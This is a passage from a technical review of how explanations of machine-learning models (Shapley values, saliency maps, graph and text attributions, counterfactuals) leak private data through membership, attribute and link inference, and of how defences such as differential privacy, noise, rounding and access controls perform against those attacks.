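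For SHAP, Müssener and colleagues tested only membership inference. Their attacker already has a person's record and its SHAP values, and looks for matching points on plots of the training data, where each point shows one record's value for a feature and the corresponding SHAP value. The attack was highly accurate in every combination, because few records share the same SHAP values. The plots show real values from the training data, but to rebuild a complete record an attacker would have to work out which points on different plots belong to the same person.

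### Rebuilding links between people

In a social network, the sensitive information may be who is connected to whom. A graph neural network makes predictions about a person, or "node", by combining that person's features with those of their connections. An explanation that lists the influential connections reveals those links directly. In *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, Olatunji, Funke and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations that score only the features also leak links.

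In one scenario, a company's product department has data on users' behaviour, and its marketing department knows which users interact. Privacy law prevents marketing from sharing the interactions. Marketing trains a model on both kinds of data and lets the product department query it for predictions and explanations. The product department can then try to recover the interactions from the feature scores in those explanations, even though the scores seem harmless because the department supplied the features itself.

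The simplest attack relies on the fact that connected people tend to have similar explanations. The model mixes each person's features with those of their connections, so it often treats connected people alike. The attacker compares each pair of explanations $e_i$ and $e_j$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

and assumes a link if the result is high. Suppose three users have the explanations (0.8, 0.1, 0), (0.7, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9). The similarity is 0.99 for the first two users and 0.01 for the first and third, so the attacker would link only the first two.

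The researchers used two networks of research articles linked by citations, Cora and CoraML, and a network of Bitcoin traders linked by trust ratings. The table gives the AUC, here the probability that an attack ranks a linked pair above an unlinked one.

| What the attacker uses | Cora | CoraML | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Predictions, features and labels | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
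| Model parameters, features and labels | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Gradient explanations only | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Zorro explanations only | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GraphLIME explanations only | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| GNNExplainer explanations only | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Gradient explanations alone revealed more than the model's parameters, features and labels did together. But these rows come from different attacks, so the differences between them don't isolate the leakage that explanations add. A closer comparison uses a method that learns the links that best fit the known features and labels. Without explanations, it scored 0.74 on Cora and 0.65 on CoraML. When extended to fit gradient explanations as well, it scored 0.95 and 0.90.

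The most revealing explanations were among the least faithful to the model. To test faithfulness, the researchers kept the features that an explanation marked as important, replaced the others with noise, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. On Cora, the prediction stayed the same 23% of the time for gradients and 89% for Zorro, a method that searches for a small set of features sufficient for the prediction. GNNExplainer marked nearly all features as equally important, so its explanations hardly differed between people. GraphLIME selected too few features to reveal much.

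The attack was weakest on the Bitcoin network, where accounts have only eight features, but much stronger on a credit network with 13. Olatunji and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to linked people resembling each other in the credit network but not in the Bitcoin network. With gradient explanations for only 30% of the nodes, the simple attack still scored 0.88 on Cora and 0.84 on the credit network.

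These scores make the attack look more precise than it would be in use. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, but in real networks almost all pairs are unlinked. Cora's 2,708 articles form about 3.7 million pairs, of which at most 10,858 are linked. An attack that wrongly flagged 1% of the unlinked pairs would produce about 37,000 false links, more than three times the number of real ones. An attacker could still check whether two particular people are connected, or look only at the pairs with the highest similarity.

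Adding noise to the other data doesn't necessarily stop this kind of attack. *ReconXF* (2025) considers an attacker who sees accurate explanations but only deliberately noisy features and labels. The attack could still recover the structure of the graph by removing some of the noise and combining the result with the explanations.

### Written explanations and language models

A service may explain a text model's output by scoring each word, or each token (a word or part of one), for its influence on that output. A language model may also write out its reasoning before it answers. The private information could be a user's question or a hidden prompt in which a company has placed customer records or instructions.

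Explanations often repeat the input, leaving nothing to reconstruct, as with Amazon's text explainer. Visible reasoning can do the same, as when a medical assistant begins by noting that the patient takes lithium. Anyone who can read the reasoning then learns that detail. Testing for this leak only requires counting how often private details from the prompt reappear in the reasoning.

Inversion is necessary when the explanation omits a detail but depends on it. For example, the assistant might write that ibuprofen could raise the patient's mood medication to a toxic level, and a reader who knows some pharmacology would guess lithium. This is attribute inference, so the result should be compared, as usual, with what the reader could have guessed from the answer alone.

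Text is harder to reconstruct than tabular data when the explanation gives token scores without the words. In a table, the first score always belongs to the same feature, such as income, so an attacker can learn how incomes relate to scores. In a text, the fifth score could belong to any word, and its size also depends on the words around it. The number of scores reveals roughly how long the text is. An attacker who knows the template of a form letter might be able to fill in one missing word, but recovering an unknown passage would probably be much harder.

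There is very little evidence on any of this. None of the 25 attack studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed targets text. Allana and colleagues mention research showing that language models leak private data from their prompts, including example records that developers put there to guide the model. That research shows the prompt is worth attacking, but not that explanations make it easier to recover. Researchers would still have to measure how much more private data leaks when a model's reasoning and token scores are visible, counting copied details separately from inferred ones.

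## Defences and what each one protects

A lender can defend its explanations when it trains the model, when it computes an explanation, and when it stores or sends the report. These measures don't all protect the same people. Oksuz and colleagues consider the label "privacy-preserving" too broad because a method can hide who was in the training data and still let an attacker reconstruct an applicant's income.

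### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of a randomised procedure. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, give the standard definition. A training procedure $F$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[F(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[F(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in at most one record, and any set $S$ of possible results. Suppose $D$ includes a certain past borrower and $D'$ does not. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, including the borrower makes no result more than about 11% likelier. With $\varepsilon = 1$ a result can become nearly three times as likely, and with $\varepsilon = 5$ about 150 times. The term $\delta$ allows a small chance that the limit fails.

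The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps how far each record can move the model's parameters at each step and adds random noise to the combined change. The guarantee then extends to anything the lender computes from the finished model without using the training data again, including explanations. Some explanation methods do use private data again, such as reference samples from customer records. Oksuz and colleagues point to a 2022 method by Patel and others that protects this data separately.

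The applicant gets no such protection, because their record is in neither $D$ nor $D'$. The service feeds the record into the model after training, and the guarantee does not limit how strongly the explanation depends on it. Suppose private training changes the loan model's weights from 0.02, 0.01 and −0.05 to 0.018, 0.012 and −0.045. The applicant's Shapley values become 0.27, −0.18 and −0.18. The attacker learns the new weights from two queries, divides as before, and again finds an income of 55,000, an age of 30 and nine debts.

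### Tests of private training

In their July 2025 study of attribute inference, Allana and colleagues repeated the attack against three defences: private training, synthetic training data, and noise on the explanations. They tested each defence at different settings, using four datasets and four explanation methods, for a total of 352 tests, and ran each test five times.

Private training weakened the attack in 44% of 128 tests and strengthened it in the rest. A smaller $\varepsilon$ did not help. Private training also made the models much less accurate, as the table shows. The table's first row follows from the number of records in each class.

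| Accuracy (%) | Census | Credit | COMPAS | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the commoner outcome | 75.9 | 77.9 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary training | 84.6 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 56.5 |
| Private training, $\varepsilon \approx 5$ | 76.1 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 |
| Private training, $\varepsilon \approx 0.01$ | 73.7 | 37.9 | 65.7 | 50.0 |

The private models had learned almost nothing useful, yet their explanations exposed people about as much as those of the non-private models. With integrated gradients, private training never changed the attack's success by more than 0.4 percentage points on the census data or 0.9 on the hospital data. Results with LIME varied more, with the attack's success falling by 37 points in one COMPAS test and rising by 18 in one hospital test. These models were too poor to deploy, so the tests provide little evidence of how much accuracy a well-tuned private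 model would lose.

Evidence is mixed on whether privacy protections make explanations worse. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, cites experiments in which saliency maps explained a model's decisions less well as the privacy guarantee became stricter. *Explanations Leak* (2026), which combines differential privacy with active learning to prevent membership inference from counterfactuals, found that private training does not necessarily make explanations worse.

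Training the target model on synthetic records that imitate the real ones did no better at protecting queries. Allana and colleagues found that it weakened the attack in 48% of 96 tests. The attack's success fell by at most 9 points and rose by as much as 27, both with LIME. The target model's accuracy fell by up to 12 points.

Dropout, a common safeguard against memorisation, generally made Luo and colleagues' attacks on Shapley values more accurate. It switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training, so that the network can't rely on a few of them to memorise examples. Luo and colleagues added it after each hidden layer, at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. They explain that dropout smooths the model's decision boundaries, which makes the relationship between inputs and Shapley values easier to learn. At 80%, the attack with auxiliary data still worked, but the attack without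 it produced estimates for fewer features, because the network had learned too little and kept some of its random starting behaviour.

### Differential privacy for a single explanation

Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot protect individual explanations. The record to hide would be the applicant's own, so the service would have to give any two applicants nearly indistinguishable explanations. Someone refused because of heavy debts would get much the same explanation as someone refused because of a low income, and neither would learn anything from it.

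This objection is strong against a strict guarantee, but the guarantee can be looser. Local differential privacy applies the definition to single records. As Manna and Sett state it, a mechanism $F$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[F(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[F(x') = y]$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every output $y$. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets the explanations differ more. A service can meet the condition by adding Laplace noise, whose average size is $\Delta / \varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest change in the explanation that a change of input can cause.

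In the loan example, if incomes run from 0 to 200,000, the Shapley value for income can change by $0.02 \times 200 = 4$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has an average size of 4, which obscures the applicant's true value of 0.30. To bring the average error down to 0.03, the lender would need $\varepsilon \approx 133$. One income could then make a report $e^{133}$ times as likely as another, so the noise would provide no real protection.

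The lender could instead hide only the differences between similar applicants. If the guarantee covers incomes within 5,000 of each other, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and $\varepsilon = 1$ gives an average error of 0.1. The explanation would usually still show that income counted in the applicant's favour. An attacker would misjudge the income by 5,000 on average, so they would learn roughly what the applicant earns. It is an open question which inputs the noise should make indistinguishable, and Oksuz and colleagues say that formal defences for query records need to answer it explicitly.

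*XRand* (2022) shows that a single sample's explanation can be randomised in this way, using local differential privacy. However, according to Oksuz and colleagues, its tests concern attackers who use explanations to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and nobody has validated it against reconstruction.

### Rounding and withholding values

A service can also make its explanations less detailed to try to protect the applicant against anyone who obtains the report, whether by interception, theft or sharing.

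Suppose the lender rounds each Shapley value to one decimal, which introduces an error of at most 0.05. An attacker who knows the weights and the reference sample exactly can still determine income to within $0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5$ thousand, age to within $0.05 / 0.01 = 5$ years, and the number of debts to within one. Rounding also makes it harder to learn the weights from the lender's replies, but an attacker can largely overcome this with widely spaced queries. If two invented applicants' incomes differ by 100,000, their Shapley values for income differ by 2.0, and rounding changes that difference by at most 0.1, or 5%.

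Luo and colleagues tested coarser values by restricting each feature's Shapley values to 5, 10 or 20 levels, using 1,600 queries to a neural network deployed on Google's platform. Rounding to one decimal in the loan example is comparable, because if incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000, most applicants' values for income fall on about 13 levels. The attack with auxiliary data was hardly affected at any setting. The attack without auxiliary data became less accurate and gave fewer answers, because more of the invented records tied with the victim's and the feature values of those tied records were more spread out.

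Luo and colleagues attribute the first result to the number of possible explanations. Five levels for each of 14 features allow about six billion, so 1,600 records will probably still have distinct ones. A simpler and possibly more important reason is that the rounding mostly removed precision the attacker didn't have. If the Shapley value is proportional to the feature, five equal levels divide the feature's range into fifths, and placing the estimate in the middle of the right fifth gives an average error of about 5% of the range. Even without rounding, the attack was off by about 10% on average.

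The lender could also release fewer values. Luo and colleagues kept only the features whose Shapley values vary most between people, since these are the most useful in an explanation. They then measured the error on those features alone for the attack that uses auxiliary data.

| Share of features released | Error, census | Error, bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| 50% | 0.091 | 0.062 |
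| All | 0.091 | 0.064 |

The defence withholds the values that leak least, and the released features were at least as exposed as before. Luo and colleagues conclude that an attacker can recover at most the share of features released, but they didn't try to infer the withheld features from the released ones, which might be possible when features are closely related.

For images, the service can return one saliency map per photograph instead of one for each class, and withhold the network's internal activation maps. Zhao and colleagues' attack on faces worked better when it had a map for each class, and also when it had the activation maps. Their Grad-CAM results show that a smaller map isn't necessarily safer.

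### Training noise against an attacker

Adding random noise disturbs all parts of a saliency map alike, although some parts help an attacker more than others. Jeong and colleagues train a network to find and disturb the parts that help most. Their method, GNIME, protects the query image against someone who intercepts the map and the prediction.

GNIME uses two networks. The inverter, $\psi$, tries to rebuild the photograph $x$ from the prediction $f(x)$ and the map $e$. The noise generator turns $e$ into an altered map $\hat{e}$. Training alternates between them:

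1. The developer holds the generator fixed and trains the inverter on both clean and altered maps.
2. The developer holds the inverter fixed and trains the generator to minimise

$$\mathrm{MSE}(e, \hat{e}) - \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, \psi(\hat{e}, f(x))\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term keeps the altered map close to the original, and the second rewards the generator when the rebuilt photograph is wrong. The number $\lambda$, which balances the two terms, was 500 for faces and 100 for other images. After 500 rounds the developer discards the inverter and uses the generator on every map before release, leaving the target model unchanged.

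Jeong and colleagues compared this with random noise and with noise optimised separately for each image, both limited to the same average size. The table gives the share of rebuilt CelebA faces that a separate network identified correctly. When the attacker had only the prediction, that share was 2.2%.

| Map | No defence | Random noise | Noise optimised per image | GNIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
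| Grad-CAM | 11.0% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| LRP | 21.5% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 3.3% |

GNIME cut the leakage added by LRP maps from 19.3 percentage points to 1.1. It also hid details such as hats, earrings and goatees. Classifiers for eight such attributes averaged an F1 score of 0.77 on the rebuilt faces without the defence and 0.30 with it, close to the score for faces rebuilt from predictions alone.

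The maps still leaked some information about each person's handwriting. Images of handwritten digits rebuilt with the maps had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.72–0.77, compared with 0.55 for the prediction-only attack.

When the attacker trained on FaceScrub instead of CelebA, GNIME cut identification using LRP maps from 20.9% to 0.1%. However, the prediction-only attack identified 1.7% of people, and an attacker who noticed that the maps were misleading could ignore them and use that attack instead, so the defence effectively lowers identification only to 1.7%.

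To check whether the altered maps were still useful, Jeong and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its original map and by its altered map, then compared the target model's internal representations of the two results. The similarity was 0.67 to 0.81 for faces and at least 0.88 for the other datasets, where 1 means identical. They report a roughly linear trade-off in which less noise preserves the map better but protects the photograph less. The changes to the maps are hard to see, but the researchers didn't test whether people drew the same conclusions from both maps.

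### Noise on table explanations

Allana and colleagues added Laplace or Gaussian noise to feature attributions. They chose the strength of the noise at random in some tests and set it by differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ in others. Of their three defences, only this one consistently worked, weakening the attack in 119 of 128 tests (93%). They also apply the 93% to all 352 tests, but this cannot be right given their results for the other two defences. The table shows the largest fall in the attack's success at inferring sex or gender, in percentage points.

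| Explanation | Census | Credit | COMPAS | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49 | 7 | 32 | 46 |
| SmoothGrad | 44 | 10 | 22 | 38 |
| SHAP | 49 | 13 | 37 | 45 |
| LIME | 48 | 2 | 9 | 22 |

The gains on the credit data are small because the attack was already close to guessing. The best result, a 49.47% fall for integrated gradients on the census data, overstates the protection. After that fall, the attack was right at most 50.5% of the time. But about two thirds of the people in the census data are men, so an attacker who ignored the explanations and always answered "male" would be right about 66% of the time. The noise can't push a sensible attacker below that level, so the real reduction was at most about 34 points.

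Noise left the target model's accuracy unchanged, since it altered only the explanations. Allana and colleagues also tested the explanations on three measures of faithfulness to the model, one of which checks whether removing the features with high attributions changes the output most. They report that the scores mostly stayed near their original level, although SmoothGrad did worse on one measure in the census and hospital data.

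These stable scores are surprising, because noise strong enough to hide a person's sex must change the attribution for sex, often including its sign, which makes that attribution unreliable as an explanation. The measures may be insensitive to such changes. Manna and Sett argue that no universally valid test of faithfulness exists, because nobody has a true account of a model's reasoning to compare explanations with. A lender should therefore check directly whether noisy reports still give applicants the right reasons.

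### Attackers who adapt to noise

An attacker who knows that noise has been added to explanations can train on noisy ones. Jeong and colleagues accounted for this by training a new attack network on the altered maps for each defence. Random noise gave only modest protection against an attack network trained this way.

Allana and colleagues may not have done the same. They split the records available for the attack equally between training and testing, but their timing figures for calibrated noise cover only half of those records. The attack model may therefore have been trained on clean explanations and tested on noisy ones, whereas a real attacker who queried the protected service would receive noisy explanations from the start. Allana and colleagues attribute the result to noise misleading the attack classifier, which also suggests that the classifier was not trained on noisy explanations.

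The difference could be large. In the earlier integrated gradients example, the attribution for sex was +0.019 for every man and −0.081 for every woman. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would make many men's values negative, and an attacker who relied on the sign would mistake those men for women. An attacker who trained on noisy values would move the dividing line to about −0.03, two and a half standard deviations from either group, and would almost always be right.

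Attackers can also reduce noise by averaging. If the service adds fresh noise each time it explains a record, the average of $n$ reports has an error $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than that of a single report. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.30 in the Shapley value for income leaves the applicant's income uncertain by about 15,000, but 100 reports on the same application reduce that to 1,500. An outsider can't request these reports without knowing the record, but they could accumulate in storage if the lender recomputed its explanations every night. Attackers can also submit their own inputs repeatedly to average out the noise while they learn how the model behaves.

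The lender can prevent much of this by generating the noise once per record and reusing it. GNIME has the same effect because its generator computes the altered map from only the original map and the prediction. However, GNIME has no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger attack network might undo the changes. Oksuz and colleagues note that studies often test defences only against a fixed attacker, and they list adaptive attacks among the open problems.

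### Controlling who can read a report

The attacks on applicants usually depend on a report that the service correctly produced for someone else. The lender can make such reports harder to obtain by treating them as personal data and protecting them like the application form. Oksuz and colleagues recommend:

- checking the identity of anyone who opens a stored report
- giving staff and contractors access only to the reports they need
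- encrypting reports in storage and in transit
- deleting them after a set period
- keeping a log of who has read them

These controls protect the query record without making the explanation less useful to the applicant. They don't help once the applicant has posted a report online or an authorised recipient has passed it on. Researchers have proposed these controls but have not measured how much they reduce explanation attacks. The reduction would depend mostly on how well a company ran them.

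Query limits apply earlier, while the attacker is learning how inputs relate to explanations. They offer weak protection here because Luo and colleagues' attacks worked with 100 queries, and an attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. Oksuz and colleagues add that some attacks with few queries look like ordinary use.

### Outputs that stay open

Protecting the explanation may achieve little if the service returns an exact prediction with it. Suppose the lender rounds the Shapley values in the loan example to 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2 but still reports the exact score of 0.45. The rounded values put income between 52,500 and 57,500 and age between 20 and 30. If the attacker also knows that the applicant has nine debts, the score gives

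$$0.02\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_2 = 1.40$$

Only incomes from 55,000 to 57,500 and ages from 25 to 30 satisfy this equation and both ranges, so the exact score has halved the uncertainty about each.

A service that protects only its predictions can still leak private information through its explanations. MemGuard, for example, alters confidence scores to hinder membership inference. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks using explanations still scored 0.872 to 0.885 against it, where 0.5 is guessing, because MemGuard left the explanations unchanged. A service therefore has to test everything it releases together.

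Withholding all explanations means attackers have none to steal, but it doesn't stop them from deriving their own, as in Zhao and colleagues' surrogate attack on faces.

GNIME doesn't protect against the surrogate attack, so Jeong and colleagues tried a separate defence, which distorts the model's confidence scores to make it harder to copy. With this defence, the rebuilt faces had a structural similarity of 0.493 to the originals, about the same as the 0.496 for faces rebuilt from LRP maps protected by GNIME, but every user gets less accurate confidence scores.

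### Anonymised counterfactuals

Counterfactuals need a different defence, because those based on real records expose past customers. Goethals and colleagues propose making each counterfactual fit at least $k$ people. The refused applicant might see a health worker aged 45 to 50 in a particular county, instead of a 47-year-old vet in a named town there. If ten customers fit the description, nobody can tell which of them it is based on.

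This prevents linkage only if the ten customers differ in their private details. If all ten had once been bankrupt, anyone who knew that the vet was among them would still learn that the vet had been bankrupt. Broad ranges also make the advice less dependable. The lender might approve an applicant with debts of 8,000 and refuse one with 12,000, so a customer told to aim for "debts of 8,000 to 12,000" could reach that range and still be refused.

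Differential privacy has a similar drawback. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* describes classifiers with noise added to their weights. A counterfactual can cross the noisy model's decision boundary without reaching the real one, so a person who followed the advice would still be refused. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which differentially private counterfactuals made a model harder to copy, so that the attack performed about as well as it did without any counterfactuals. This protects the model's owner, but it doesn't show that an applicant is safe if someone intercepts a counterfactual that repeats most of their application.

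### Defences published in 2026

The newest defences mainly address membership inference. *DeepLeak* caps extreme attributions, hides some of them, and adds noise according to how sensitive each one is. Oksuz and colleagues report that these measures cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% while reducing usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. Because the measures alter the explanation, they might also hinder reconstruction, but that would need a separate test.

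*TIER* (2026) changes how the developer trains the model. It targets attacks like the one Liu and colleagues designed, which uses an explanation to guide changes to the input. It lowered the attack's success across five datasets, two types of model and seven explanation methods, while largely preserving accuracy and the quality of the explanations. It protects training records, but its design does not limit how much an explanation reveals about a new query.

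*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) studies banks that train a fraud detector together without pooling their customers' data. Without a defence, a membership attack on SHAP values from a centrally trained version was right 61.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The paper's method, DP-FedSHAP, scales down any explanation whose vector length exceeds 0.8, then adds Laplace noise with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1.2.

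Noise of this kind could in principle also protect the transaction being explained, but this is hard with many features. Each explanation has 40 values, with an average size of at most about 0.13 after scaling. Noise with an average size of $0.8 / 1.2 \approx 0.67$ is already more than five times as large. Yet the differences between two scaled explanations can total up to about 10 across all 40 values, so the same noise hides which transaction an explanation describes with an $\varepsilon$ of about 15, not 1.2. Reducing that $\varepsilon$ to 1.2 would require noise more than twelve times larger.
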